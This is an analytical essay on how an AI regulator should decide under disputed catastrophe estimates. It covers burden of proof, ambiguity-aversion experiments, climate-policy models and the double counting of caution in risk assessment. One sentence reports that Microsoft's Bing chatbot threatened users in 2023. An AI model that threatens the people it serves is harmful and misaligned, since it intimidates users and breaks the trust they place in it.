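The burden of proof gives one option a similar advantage, and the size of that advantage depends on how much proof the law requires. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, separates the question of who bears the burden from how much proof they must provide. The Rio Declaration does not assign the burden to anyone. The Wingspread statement puts it on whoever proposes the activity but sets no standard of proof. A "super-strong" version of the precautionary principle requires the activity to wait until science shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this demands certainty, whereas proof beyond reasonable doubt in US criminal cases requires a probability somewhere above 99%.

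Opponents of precaution have an opposite principle. Kaivanto describes a strong "innovation principle", advocated by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, under which speculative worries should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict it.

In the original example, permission is better if either of the two less worried advisers is right, which has a probability of two thirds if each adviser gets equal weight. If the legal standard is only which side is more likely to be right, the regulator permits the system whoever has the burden of proof. If the standard is 90%, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. When the evidence is poor, a demanding standard therefore makes the outcome depend on who has the burden. Under the super-strong version, the developer would lose even if all three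 advisers put the danger at one in a billion.

Kaivanto recommends the weak versions of both principles, under which the regulator counts the expected losses from both wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing it. If the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones at all, she should avoid the mistake with the larger expected loss. At the average credence, the expected loss is about 20 units from wrongly blocking the system and about 14 from wrongly allowing it, so she permits it. When the evidence is informative and the losses are closer, she should wait and monitor, for example by allowing a trial of limited size and length.

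Yet the party with the burden of proof may not control the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent governments from getting that evidence. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Unprecedented harms also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, which helped engineers discount the warnings.

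Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, Canada and the UK had adopted only one of the 15, a public institute for AI safety.

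They answer the objection that such rules would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. Others object that process rules could lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering it. The second reply may overlook that officials can also misread information or use it selectively. Still, the argument fits the regulator's position well. When restriction was safe, learning which adviser was right was worth about 3.3 units to her on the average credence, so she could justify a reporting rule that gave her this knowledge for 1 unit.

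Process rules are also less likely than a ban to let a rival take the lead, because they slow developers down less. But they mostly produce evidence about p, the danger from systems that the regulator can inspect. When the rival is in another country, she will learn little about r from a domestic developer's safety reports, and will need intelligence on foreign projects or a mutual inspection agreement.

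## What climate models and experiments show about ambiguity aversion

Officials may not treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and even if they do, the difference may be too small to change a policy. Economists have tested for ambiguity aversion in experiments with urns and cards. They have also calculated its effect on climate policy, where, as with AI, experts disagree about the size of the danger.

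### Bad arithmetic or a real preference?

In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy reported that people who dislike unknown odds also tend to dislike compound risks, in which the odds are known but come in two stages. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an urn holds only red balls or only black ones. A bet on red wins with probability one half, just as it does with 50 balls of each colour. Anyone who values the two-stage bet less has apparently failed to combine the probabilities. If ambiguity aversion occurs mainly among the same people, a sceptic could attribute the usual choices between Ellsberg's urns to the same mistake.

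Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, tested this by adding an urn that puts the bettor in much the same position as the regulator. The bettor isn't told what the urn contains, but one expert with an excellent record thinks all the balls are red, and another with an equally good record thinks they are all black. Berger and Bosetti asked 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan to compare bets on this and other urns with a bet on an urn holding 50 balls of each colour. The students chose which colour to bet on, and a winning bet paid €15. About 71% were indifferent between the even urn and the coin-toss urn, so they had no trouble combining the probabilities. But 62% preferred the even urn to the one the experts disagreed about, and 70% preferred it to an Ellsberg urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix.

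The same choices produced a similar but weaker pattern among people who work on climate policy. Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* reports on 80 participants in the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Only 43 were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities. The prize was €50, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money. Of the 80, 57.5% preferred the urn with an even mix to the one with an unknown mix, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown mix.

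The Paris participants had more trouble than the students with the coin toss. Only 51% of them, and 35% of the negotiators, treated it as equivalent to the even urn. Yet negotiators were about as likely as everyone else to be sensitive to ambiguity. Participants who had made better use of climate forecasts earlier in the interview also did better on the coin toss, but they were no less sensitive to ambiguity. The two papers use the same students and overlapping groups from Paris, so they amount to one body of evidence.

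*Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) provides a stronger test because its participants included 84 actuaries, who price risks for a living. The actuaries were recruited at a professional congress in Berlin and had an average of 13 years' experience. They bet on the colour of a card for €200, with one in ten playing for real money, and 125 students made the same bets for €20. The table shows how much less participants valued each bet than one on a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards.

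| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal chances | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with equal chances | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Any mix of 100 cards | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The students marked down the more complicated compound risk heavily, while the actuaries hardly did. Both groups marked down the unknown mix by the same amount, though the actuaries should have marked it down less if poor arithmetic explained ambiguity aversion. Among the actuaries, dislike of compound risk was not significantly correlated with dislike of ambiguity.

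These people were only moderately averse to ambiguity. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, students also valued a bet that paid either €25 or €4. With even odds, they valued it at between €11.92 and €13.22 on average. When one expert was certain of the higher prize and the other of the lower, they valued it at between €10.25 and €11.80. Someone following maxmin expected utility would have valued the bet with disagreeing experts at €4, because one expert was certain it would pay that amount. Only two of the 169 students who answered consistently valued it that low, or nine on a looser count. The smooth ambiguity model therefore describes how people choose much better than the worst-case rule does.

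### Why a common preference may not be a justified one

Berger and Bosetti think their results strengthen the case for using ambiguity-averse models to advise governments. The results do rebut the objection that ambiguity aversion comes from miscalculating probabilities. But they don't rebut the main objection, which is that ambiguity aversion violates the sure-thing principle, because someone can violate that principle while calculating every probability correctly.

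Participants in the experiments also had little reason to suspect a rigged urn. They chose their own winning colour, so nobody could have filled the urn to make them lose. If they were still wary, that would fit Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people misapply a useful habit.

How people respond to criticism of their ambiguity aversion is better evidence of whether it is a mistake than how many people share it. Many of Ellsberg's subjects stood by their choices after seeing the contradiction. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, contrast this with the Allais paradox, where the probabilities are known and people often change their minds once someone explains the inconsistency. This suggests that ambiguity aversion is more than a careless error, but people can defend a mistake even after hearing the argument against it. More than four in ten of the Paris participants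 were not ambiguity averse, so a regulator who adopted the majority's attitude would override a large minority.

Caution that the public favors can also be expensive. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) surveyed Americans to estimate how much they would pay each year to remove each of three possible threats from their drinking water: traces of prescription drugs, the chemical BPA from plastic bottles, and the weedkiller atrazine. For two of the threats, they compared people who thought they were exposed with people who did not.

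| Threat | Respondents | Average payment | Thought they were exposed | Not sure | Thought they were not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 4,462 | $157 | – | – | – |
| BPA | 2,797 | $159 | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | 812 | $147 | $229 | $168 | $83 |

Viscusi and colleagues consider these payments far too high. At $10 million per life, the payments would be reasonable if each threat killed about 5,000 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. Yet the World Health Organization found that drugs in drinking water usually amount to less than a thousandth of the smallest effective dose, and it recommended no action. This comparison may overstate the excess, because one household's payment can protect several people, and from illness as well as death, but the payments still look much too large.

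It is less clear that ambiguity caused the overpayment, because Viscusi and colleagues didn't compare these respondents with a group who knew the probabilities. People who were unsure about atrazine paid $168. Someone would pay that much on average if she thought she had a 58% chance of being exposed and otherwise paid like the other two groups. For BPA, the chance would be 79%. Both probabilities are high but compatible with expected utility.

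The survey on prescription drugs ran from May 2008 to October 2009, while the number of national news stories about the threat rose from 109 to 296. The share of people willing to pay $200 was six percentage points lower in the later part of the survey. Viscusi and colleagues think this is because the coverage made the threat less ambiguous. But readers may have concluded that the threat was small, and the later surveys also took place during a recession. The surveys are better evidence that people overreact to unfamiliar dangers than that they dislike unknown probabilities.

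### How much ambiguity aversion changes climate policy

Climate economists disagree about climate sensitivity, how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. Millner and colleagues took 20 published probability distributions for it, gave them equal weight and applied the smooth ambiguity model. To estimate the economic losses from warming, they used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of how growth, emissions and climate affect one another.

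They compared business as usual with a policy designed to limit carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level. They measured the policy's benefit as the sustained percentage rise in consumption that would be equally good for society. Their parameter for ambiguity aversion, ξ, is zero for someone indifferent to ambiguity, and they consider values from 5 to 10 roughly plausible.

The result depends mainly on the assumed damage from severe warming. DICE's standard assumption is that 5°C of warming does damage equal to only 6.5% of economic output. Under that assumption, with a utility curvature of 2 and no ambiguity aversion, the policy is worth 0.63% of consumption. Raising ambiguity aversion (ξ) to 50, far beyond the plausible range, increases this to only 0.76%.

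Millner and colleagues then tried a damage curve from Martin Weitzman, which gives the same losses at 2.5°C but rises steeply above that, reaching 9% of output at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. With this curve, the policy was worth at least 20% of consumption even without ambiguity aversion. Raising the ambiguity aversion parameter ξ to 10 made the policy worth much more for almost every utility curvature they tried.

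In the smooth ambiguity model, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on how much expected utility differs between estimates of climate sensitivity. If severe warming does modest damage, a pessimistic estimate implies a future only slightly poorer than an optimistic one does, so ambiguity aversion has little effect. If damage rises sharply past a threshold, pessimistic estimates imply disaster and the ambiguity premium becomes large.

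The timing of new evidence mattered less. Millner and colleagues calculated the benefit twice, assuming first that the ambiguity would disappear after three decades and then that it would last forever. Under standard damages with ξ at 10, the two results were almost identical.

### When ambiguity aversion weakens precaution

Millner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ambiguity aversion leads to larger emissions cuts if the cuts bring the expected utilities under different estimates closer together, and to smaller cuts if they push them further apart. Suppose emissions do no harm according to one model but might do a lot according to another. Cutting emissions costs the same under both models but helps only under the second, where expected utility is lower. Cuts therefore narrow the gap, and an ambiguity-averse government makes larger ones.

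Aversion to ambiguity about a policy's cost can instead favour a weaker policy. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) summarises a model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang that separates three sources of ambiguity. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions to 51.5% below business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity raises this cut to 56.9% when the ambiguity is about climate sensitivity and to 54.1% when it is about economic damage, but lowers it to 48.8% when it is about the cost of reducing emissions.

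Ambiguity aversion moves the best policy by only about three to five percentage points in these cases, and the effects can offset one another. Beliefs about the size of the danger can matter more. If the government thinks scientists have overstated warming or its damage, the best reduction can fall sharply or even to zero.

Research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe raises the same issue. Suppose the regulator has permitted the system in the running example and can spend 2 units on safety research that would reduce the danger by 35%. At a severity weight of 3, her expected loss is between 3 and 30 units without the research. With it, her expected loss is between about 4 and 21.5 units, including the 2 spent on the research. The α-maxmin rule, which gives weight α to the worst estimate and the rest to the best, favours the research if α is above 0.1.

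Now suppose the research would either remove 80% of the danger or increase it by 10%, perhaps by helping developers build more powerful systems. If she thinks these effects are equally likely, the average reduction is still 35%, and the research lowers her average expected loss from 14 units to 11.1. But it also raises her worst case from 30 units to 35, while lowering her best case only from 3 to 2.6. Under the α-maxmin rule, she therefore rejects the research for any α above about 0.07. Ambiguity aversion makes her more willing to fund research that she knows will help, but it can also stop her from funding research that will probably help a great deal.

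### Opposite advice from the same science

The choice of decision rule can matter more than the assumptions economists usually argue about. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, use a simple model in which society divides its wealth between consumption now and investments that pay off in an uncertain future climate. They hold constant the science, the range of probability estimates, the attitude to risk and the weight given to the future. In their simulation, a government that follows maxmin expected utility acts on climate change immediately. A government that follows Bewley's rule, under which it departs from the status quo only if every estimate favours a change, continues with business as usual.

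Expected utility falls between the two rules. Chambers and Melkonyan find that the choice between these rules affects policy much more than how curved utility is, which economists have long debated.

The same thing can happen in the running example if the system is already on the market. The regulator would withdraw it under maxmin expected utility, but under Bewley's rule she would leave it there because her advisers disagree.

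Bewley's rule and maxmin expected utility are both defensible. Gilboa and three co-authors distinguish choices that a decision maker can convince others are right from choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. Bewley's rule meets the first standard, and maxmin expected utility meets the second. A regulator could reasonably want to meet either standard, so expert disagreement alone doesn't determine which AI policy a government should adopt.

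### What carries over to AI

The climate models suggest that a regulator should look at how much expected losses differ between estimates, and whether restriction would narrow the gap. They don't establish how averse to ambiguity she should be. She might take a measure of aversion from the experiments, but it is hard to apply to a catastrophe.

*Ellsberg re-revisited* found that people were less averse to a given amount of ambiguity when more was at stake for them overall. Berger and Bosetti therefore caution against the exponential form of the smooth model, which the earlier calculations for the regulator used. A function with constant relative ambiguity aversion of about 0.5 fits their data better. If the regulator uses this function and society starts with 4,000 units, as in an earlier calculation, her ambiguity premium is about 0.01 units. Her relative ambiguity aversion would have to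 be around 350 for the premium to reach the 6 units needed for restriction.

The premium is so small because her advisers' estimates differ by less than one percentage point, while the chance of winning from an Ellsberg urn could be anything from 0 to 100%. The right premium could still be more than negligible, since a parameter measured with bets of up to €35 may not apply to a whole society. But she can't cite these experiments to support a premium large enough to change her decision.

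The experiments also involved prizes and probabilities near one half, rather than rare disasters. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often seek ambiguity when an event is unlikely. But surveys of insurers, who price losses, typically find that they charge more when the probability is ambiguous. Their behaviour is probably the better guide to how officials would react to a disputed danger from AI, though insurers have their own money at stake.

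Climate and AI differ most in the evidence behind the estimates. Millner and colleagues treat the basic physics of climate, such as the fact that carbon dioxide traps heat, as beyond dispute, and detailed predictions of how much the world will warm as ambiguous. The distributions for climate sensitivity disagree, but the researchers who produce them use the same physics and can compare their models with temperature records. This gives some reason to think that the published range contains the truth and that no single study deserves much more weight than the others. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no such shared basis, so a regulator who applied the same method to 20 of them would have much less reason to trust the range or to weight the forecasts equally.

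The estimates of economic damage in climate models are weaker than the physics, and closer to the situation in AI, because nobody has observed what 5°C of warming does to a modern economy. Modellers usually estimate the damage at about 2.5°C and extend the curve upwards, using a formula that Millner and colleagues describe as "essentially unsupported by data of any sort". Millner and colleagues found the very large ambiguity premium only when they replaced this curve with a steeper one. An advocate of strict AI regulation who cites that premium as a precedent is therefore relying on an assumption about extreme damage rather than on the measured physics that makes climate science credible.

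## When extra conservatism counts the same caution twice

An ambiguity premium is supposed to account for something that the rest of the regulator's calculation leaves out, but it can easily add weight for a concern that the utilities, the probabilities or the option value already include. This double counting makes a decision look better supported than it is.

### A test for double counting

We can check whether extra caution is double counted by holding the utilities, the pooled credence and the option value fixed, and asking what reason for the extra caution remains. In the running example, the cost is fixed at 20 units, the harm at 1,000 with a severity weight of 3, and the average credence at 0.47%. The option value is zero if no better evidence is coming.

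Suppose all three advisers had put the probability of catastrophe at 0.47%, instead of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. The expected loss from permitting the system would still be 14 units, and the regulator would permit it. If she restricts it in the real case, where the advisers disagree, she needs a reason that wouldn't apply if they agreed. Many of the reasons people give for extra caution apply equally to both cases.

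| Reason for extra caution | Does it apply if the advisers agree? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe would kill a great many people | Yes | The harm, L |
| A catastrophe is worse than the same losses spread out | Yes | The severity weight, k |
| Nobody could undo a release, and better evidence is coming | Yes | Option value |
| Developers hide bad test results | Yes | The probability, p |
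| The most worried adviser may be right | No | The pooled credence |
| The advisers' estimates are far apart | No | An ambiguity premium |

The average of the advisers' estimates already includes the most worried adviser's, so the possibility that she is right is not a further reason for caution. It looks like one because it arises only when the advisers disagree.

That leaves the spread of the estimates around their average. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, built their theory on the distinction between the average and the spread. In a 2003 draft, Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of a wider spread of possible expected utilities when the average stays the same. A premium for the spread therefore passes the test. It may still be unjustified, since the test shows only that the premium doesn't repeat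 caution already counted elsewhere.

*The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1986 article on how US agencies estimated cancer risks, responds to people who wanted agencies to use higher estimates for cancer because it is an especially bad way to die. It argues that an agency that considers cancer deaths worse should put more weight on preventing them, not exaggerate how likely they are. Similarly, a school that cares most about its weakest readers should value their progress more, not overstate how well a reading programme works for them.

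Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a choice between two chemicals. A year of exposure to chemical A brings a 1-in-10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it brings a risk of 1 in 1,000. The overall risk from B is therefore 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A. They point out that aversion to risk can't justify choosing A, because the possible outcomes are the same for both chemicals and only the probability of cancer differs. Someone who still prefers A could appeal to ambiguity aversion, but not to how terrible cancer is, and she would have to accept that her caution doubles her chance of getting it.

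### The effective weight on harm

The severity weight and the worst-case estimate both multiply the harm, so a single number can describe their combined effect. Under maxmin expected utility, permitting the system counts as a loss of k × p_max × L, where p_max is the highest credible probability. A regulator who used the pooled credence p_pool with some other weight W would count the loss as W × p_pool × L. The two are equal when

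W = k × (p_max / p_pool).

In the running example, p_max/p_pool is 1% divided by 0.47%, or 2.14, so the effective weight on harm is 3 × 2.14 = 6.4. For any other rule, the effective weight is the loss the rule assigns to permission, divided by the unweighted expected loss of 4.67 units.

| Rule, with k = 3 | Loss from permitting | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, average credence | 14 | 3 |
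| α-maxmin, α = 0.6 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Smooth model, λ = 0.087 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 30 | 6.4 |
| Maximin | 3,000 | 643 |

Restriction becomes the better choice once the effective weight reaches about 4.3. A regulator who uses maximin acts as if she had averaged her advisers' estimates and then multiplied the size of the catastrophe by 643. She might have good reasons for this, but few people would openly propose multiplying by that much.

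An effective weight above 3 shows how much of the regulator's caution still needs a reason after she has settled the severity weight. It doesn't prove that she has counted anything twice. Under maxmin expected utility, she has to explain why disagreement should more than double the expected loss. There are at least five ways the extra caution can repeat what the calculation already contains.

### Conservative estimates in a worst-case rule

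Advisers may already have built caution into the figures they report. Suppose each adviser doubled their best estimate before reporting it, because they thought a regulator should hear a safe number. Their best estimates would then be 0.05%, 0.15% and 0.5%. With k = 3, the worst expected loss on those estimates is 15 units, so the regulator would permit the system even under maxmin expected utility. On the reported figures, the worst expected loss is 30 units, so she restricts it. Her effective weight is 12.9 when measured against the average of the advisers' best estimates.

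Nichols and Zeckhauser found that the US Environmental Protection Agency made its risk estimates conservative. Its 1986 guidelines sought a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk, and its assessors usually gave policymakers that figure without a range or a most likely value. A policymaker who adds a margin of safety may not realise that the estimate already includes one. Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that other policymakers may learn that assessors always exaggerate and start to discount everything they hear from them.

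Viscusi and colleagues give two more recent examples. At Superfund sites, the polluted places that the US government has chosen for cleanup, the Environmental Protection Agency measures the danger of inhaling a substance by an upper bound on the cancer risk. Its analysts often multiply this by upper-bound figures for exposure. In the second example, a federal working group estimated in 2016 that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050 would do $69 of damage, at a 3% discount rate. It also gave the 95th percentile, $212, but not the 5th, so officials could see how far the damage might exceed the estimate but not how far it might fall below it.

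A regulator can avoid counting the same caution twice by asking advisers for their best estimates and the range around them, then applying whatever caution she thinks right. Nichols and Zeckhauser also want scientists to state how likely each estimate in the range is to be correct, so that policymakers do not have to make scientific judgements.

### Unknown dangers in both the probability and the weight

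A careful adviser allows for catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Suppose this allowance makes up a third of each adviser's estimate. Without it, the average credence would be 0.31% and the expected loss at k = 3 would be 9.3 units. The allowance raises the expected loss by half, to 14.

Suppose the regulator also worries about unknown dangers, so she raises the severity weight from 3 to 4.5. This increases the expected loss by half, to 21 units, and she restricts the system. She would have permitted it with either allowance alone.

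She can avoid the mistake by asking each adviser what their number covers. If an adviser considered only known dangers, she should add the probability of unforeseen ones herself. If an unforeseen catastrophe might be worse than the foreseeable ones, she can also assign it a larger harm, because the size of a loss is separate from its probability. These adjustments are better than putting a higher weight on every catastrophe, including those the advisers have already described.

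The same problem can arise with Dominitz and Manski's residual state, which stands for all unlisted possibilities. If the advisers' estimates already include unlisted catastrophes, the residual state should cover only what those estimates leave out.

### Irreversibility as option value and as a reason for maximin

People use the word "irreversible" for two things. Society may be unable to recover from a catastrophe. This makes the catastrophe worse, so it belongs in the harm or the severity weight. A regulator may be unable to withdraw a system after its release, which adds to the option value of waiting for better evidence.

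In the earlier calculation for a system that nobody could withdraw, waiting a year for a study saved the regulator 2.4 units on average. If she then argued that an irreversible decision calls for maximin, she would restrict the system permanently and lose 20 units. She would be using irreversibility, which had justified waiting for the study, to justify ignoring its findings, even if they supported her least worried adviser.

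Viscusi and colleagues see no analytic justification for using upper-bound estimates merely to be safe, but they accept a "no regrets" argument that the economists Arrow and Fisher developed in 1974. Suppose a planner doesn't know whether future generations will value a natural area highly. She should develop less of it now than the average forecast suggests, because she can develop more later but cannot restore what she has built on. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it favours caution only while she can still learn more about the area's future value.

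In another of their examples, irreversibility makes unknown probabilities more attractive. A player has up to two rounds, each success pays 1, and a failure ends the game. One option has a known 50% chance of success in each round, so it is worth 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. The other option's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. It also succeeds half the time in the first round, but a success is evidence that its chance of success is high. This raises the chance of a second success to two thirds, so the option is worth about 0.83.

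The regulator can't rely on this effect, because she learns little from a quiet year about a danger of 1% or less. But the example shows that "we can't undo it" and "we don't know the odds" don't automatically reinforce each other, so she has to work out whether together they justify more caution or less.

### Severity weights inferred from ambiguous choices

A regulator might try to infer her severity weight from past decisions. Suppose a government was once willing to pay up to 6 units to remove a danger that threatened a loss of 1,000 units. Experts had put the probability at 0.2% on average, so the expected loss was 2 units. The government was willing to pay three times that, which seems to imply a severity weight of 3.

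But the experts had disagreed, and their highest estimate was 0.4%. If the government had acted on that estimate, it paid 6 units to avoid an expected loss of 4, so its severity weight was only 1.5. The weight of 3 would then include a factor of 2 for ambiguity. A regulator who adopted the weight of 3 and also applied maxmin expected utility would be counting ambiguity aversion twice.

| How the regulator uses the past decision | Loss from permitting | Choice |
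|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3, average credence | 14 | Permit |
| Weight of 1.5, highest credence | 15 | Permit |
| Weight of 3, highest credence | 30 | Restrict |

The first two rows are consistent ways to read the same evidence, and both favour permission. Only the combination that counts ambiguity twice leads to restriction.

Financial economists have also struggled to separate the two attitudes. Investors demand a much higher return on shares than ordinary risk aversion can easily explain. Epstein's *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010) mentions an attempt to reinterpret measured risk aversion as partly an aversion to ambiguity. The opposite mistake is also possible. Traeger's *Why Uncertainty Matters* (2012) discusses a study that assumed low risk aversion and then estimated ambiguity aversion from asset prices, so the ambiguity coefficient "picks up the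 remaining aversion" needed to explain those prices. The data determine the total aversion, but its division between risk and ambiguity depends largely on the researcher's assumptions.

Choices about dangers with well-known probabilities are a safer source for the severity weight. Governments have accurate counts of road deaths, for example, so their spending on road safety reflects little ambiguity aversion. But road accidents kill a few people at a time, and catastrophes with known probabilities are rare, so a regulator might have to ask people about hypothetical catastrophes with stated probabilities.

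### Cautious inputs multiplied together

Most estimates of a complicated risk are products of several numbers. If an assessor chooses a cautious value for each, the safety margins multiply. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, a risk depends on five independent factors, and an assessor who sets each at twice its expected value ends up with 32 times the expected risk.

Assessors at the Environmental Protection Agency made cautious assumptions at several steps when they estimated how many cancers a chemical would cause. They had to work out how much of the chemical would escape, how many people would be exposed, and how dangerous each dose was. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They assumed that companies would use new dyes for 40 years, more than three times the average. For the person at greatest risk, they imagined someone who spent an entire life outdoors at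 the most polluted spot. To convert doses from mice to humans, they compared surface areas instead of weights, which raised the estimate about 13-fold.

Each assumption can look prudent on its own, but their combined effect on the risk estimate is large. Nichols and Zeckhauser report an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that considered only two values for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate, which standard procedure would have selected, was 35,000 times the lowest.

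Analysts often set each input to a risk estimate at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose an estimate of the danger from an AI system multiplies four inputs: how many people try to misuse it, how often its safeguards fail, how often an attempt then succeeds, and how much damage a success does. Suppose also that the four are independent and equally uncertain, and that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

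Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645σ above its median, so the sum of the four is 6.58σ above its median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only 2σ. The estimate is therefore 6.58/2, or 3.29, standard deviations above the median. This puts it at about the 99.95th percentile, where the true danger has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being higher. With two factors, the estimate would be at about the 99th percentile.

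The size of the exaggeration depends on how uncertain each factor is. If the 95th percentile of each is three times its median, multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives an estimate 3⁴, or 81, times the median of the product. The product's 95th percentile is nine times its median. The estimate is also about 33 times the expected danger.

The result also depends on the four logarithms being independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a developer who neglects one safeguard tends to neglect the rest, the estimate would be at about the 98th percentile. With perfect correlation, it would be at the 95th. An assessor who wants a cautious figure should therefore combine the full distributions first, then choose a percentile of the combined distribution.

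Multiplied caution also distorts comparisons. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If assessors overstate the risk of the more dangerous one by a factor of 2 and that of the safer one by a factor of 10, the safer one looks two and a half times as dangerous. A regulator comparing AI systems could make the same mistake, because the risk estimate for a novel system has more uncertain inputs and so more places to add caution.

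Not every agency accepted the description. A letter to the same magazine, *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, insisted that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. But there is some evidence that risks were exaggerated elsewhere. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* reported in the late 1980s that every re-evaluation proposed so far, including those for arsenic, dioxin and a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, had lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about 10. People probably proposed re-evaluations for the substances whose estimates looked most inflated, so the factor may not apply to the rest.

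A regulator's most worried adviser could build up a 1% estimate in this way while acting in good faith at every step. If the regulator then judges the system by the worst credible estimate, it adds a safety margin to a figure that may already be far higher than any reasonable estimate.

### How severity raises the ambiguity premium

The severity weight and ambiguity aversion can also interact when every input is stated honestly. In the smooth ambiguity model, the regulator is indifferent between permitting and restricting the system when k = 3 and λ = 0.087. The table shows what happens when she holds λ there and raises the severity weight from 1 to 3.

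| Severity weight | Average expected loss | Equivalent certain loss | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 6.0 |

Tripling the harm triples the average expected loss but raises the smooth model's premium about ninefold. When the premium is small, it is roughly λ/2 times the variance of the expected losses across the advisers. Tripling the harm also triples the differences between those losses, which multiplies their variance by nine.

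The severity weight also changes how much influence each adviser has. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that this version of the smooth model is equivalent to finding the least favourable weights on the estimates, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. The most worried adviser's weight was about 80% in the earlier calculation, where k = 3, but is only about 50% at k = 1. A regulator who judges a catastrophe to be worse therefore also acts as though that adviser were more credible.

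The premium for disagreement among advisers should grow with the severity of the harm, because the same disagreement matters more when the harm is terrible than when it is trivial. This does not count the same caution twice, because the premium would be zero at any severity weight if the advisers agreed. Ordinary risk aversion works in a similar way. People who pay more than the expected loss to insure their houses often leave their umbrellas uninsured.

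It is harder to say how fast the premium should grow. If it had grown in proportion to the harm, from 0.7 units to about 2, permitting the system would count as a loss of 16 and the regulator would permit it. So about 4 of the 6 units that bring her to the point of restriction come from holding λ fixed while the stakes rise.

Holding λ fixed is also less natural than it sounds, because its meaning depends on the units. The regulator could express the same severity judgement by leaving the harm at 1,000 units and dividing the cost of restriction by three, to 6.7. At λ = 0.087, permission would then be equivalent to a certain loss of 5.3, which is less than 6.7, so she would permit the system. In the original units she is indifferent, though her values and evidence are the same. A theorem in the 2003 draft by Klibanoff and colleagues explains the discrepancy by showing that anyone who rescales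 the utilities has to rescale φ to match. A λ of 0.087 in the original units therefore becomes 0.26 in the new ones.

The premium still grows about ninefold if φ takes the form that Berger and Bosetti favour, constant relative ambiguity aversion. Under that form, tripling everything, including what society has to start with, would triple the premium, but the severity weight triples only the harm.

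Hansen and Miao warn more generally against carrying an ambiguity parameter from one setting to another, as economists often do with risk aversion. The regulator should therefore choose λ after fixing the severity weight. She could ask what certain loss she would accept in place of an expected loss that might be 3, 9 or 30 units. If her answer is 20, she is at the threshold for restriction, but she has to justify the 6 units above the average of 14 by the disagreement among the estimates. If she chose a high λ because the outcome is a catastrophe, she has counted its severity twice.

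### Can severity and ambiguity be kept apart?

The best defence against the charge of double counting is that the severity of an outcome is separate from the ambiguity of the evidence about it. A catastrophe is equally bad whether its probability is known or disputed, and experts can disagree just as widely about a minor harm. In the smooth model, the utilities represent severity, the weights μ represent beliefs about the probability estimates, and φ represents the attitude to ambiguity, so the regulator can change any one of them without changing the others.

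Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin expected utility does not separate the decision maker's evidence from her caution. A wide credal set could mean that she has poor evidence, or that she has good evidence and is very cautious. So if a regulator's set stretches up to 1%, nobody can tell from the set alone whether the factor of 2.14 reflects her evidence or her caution.

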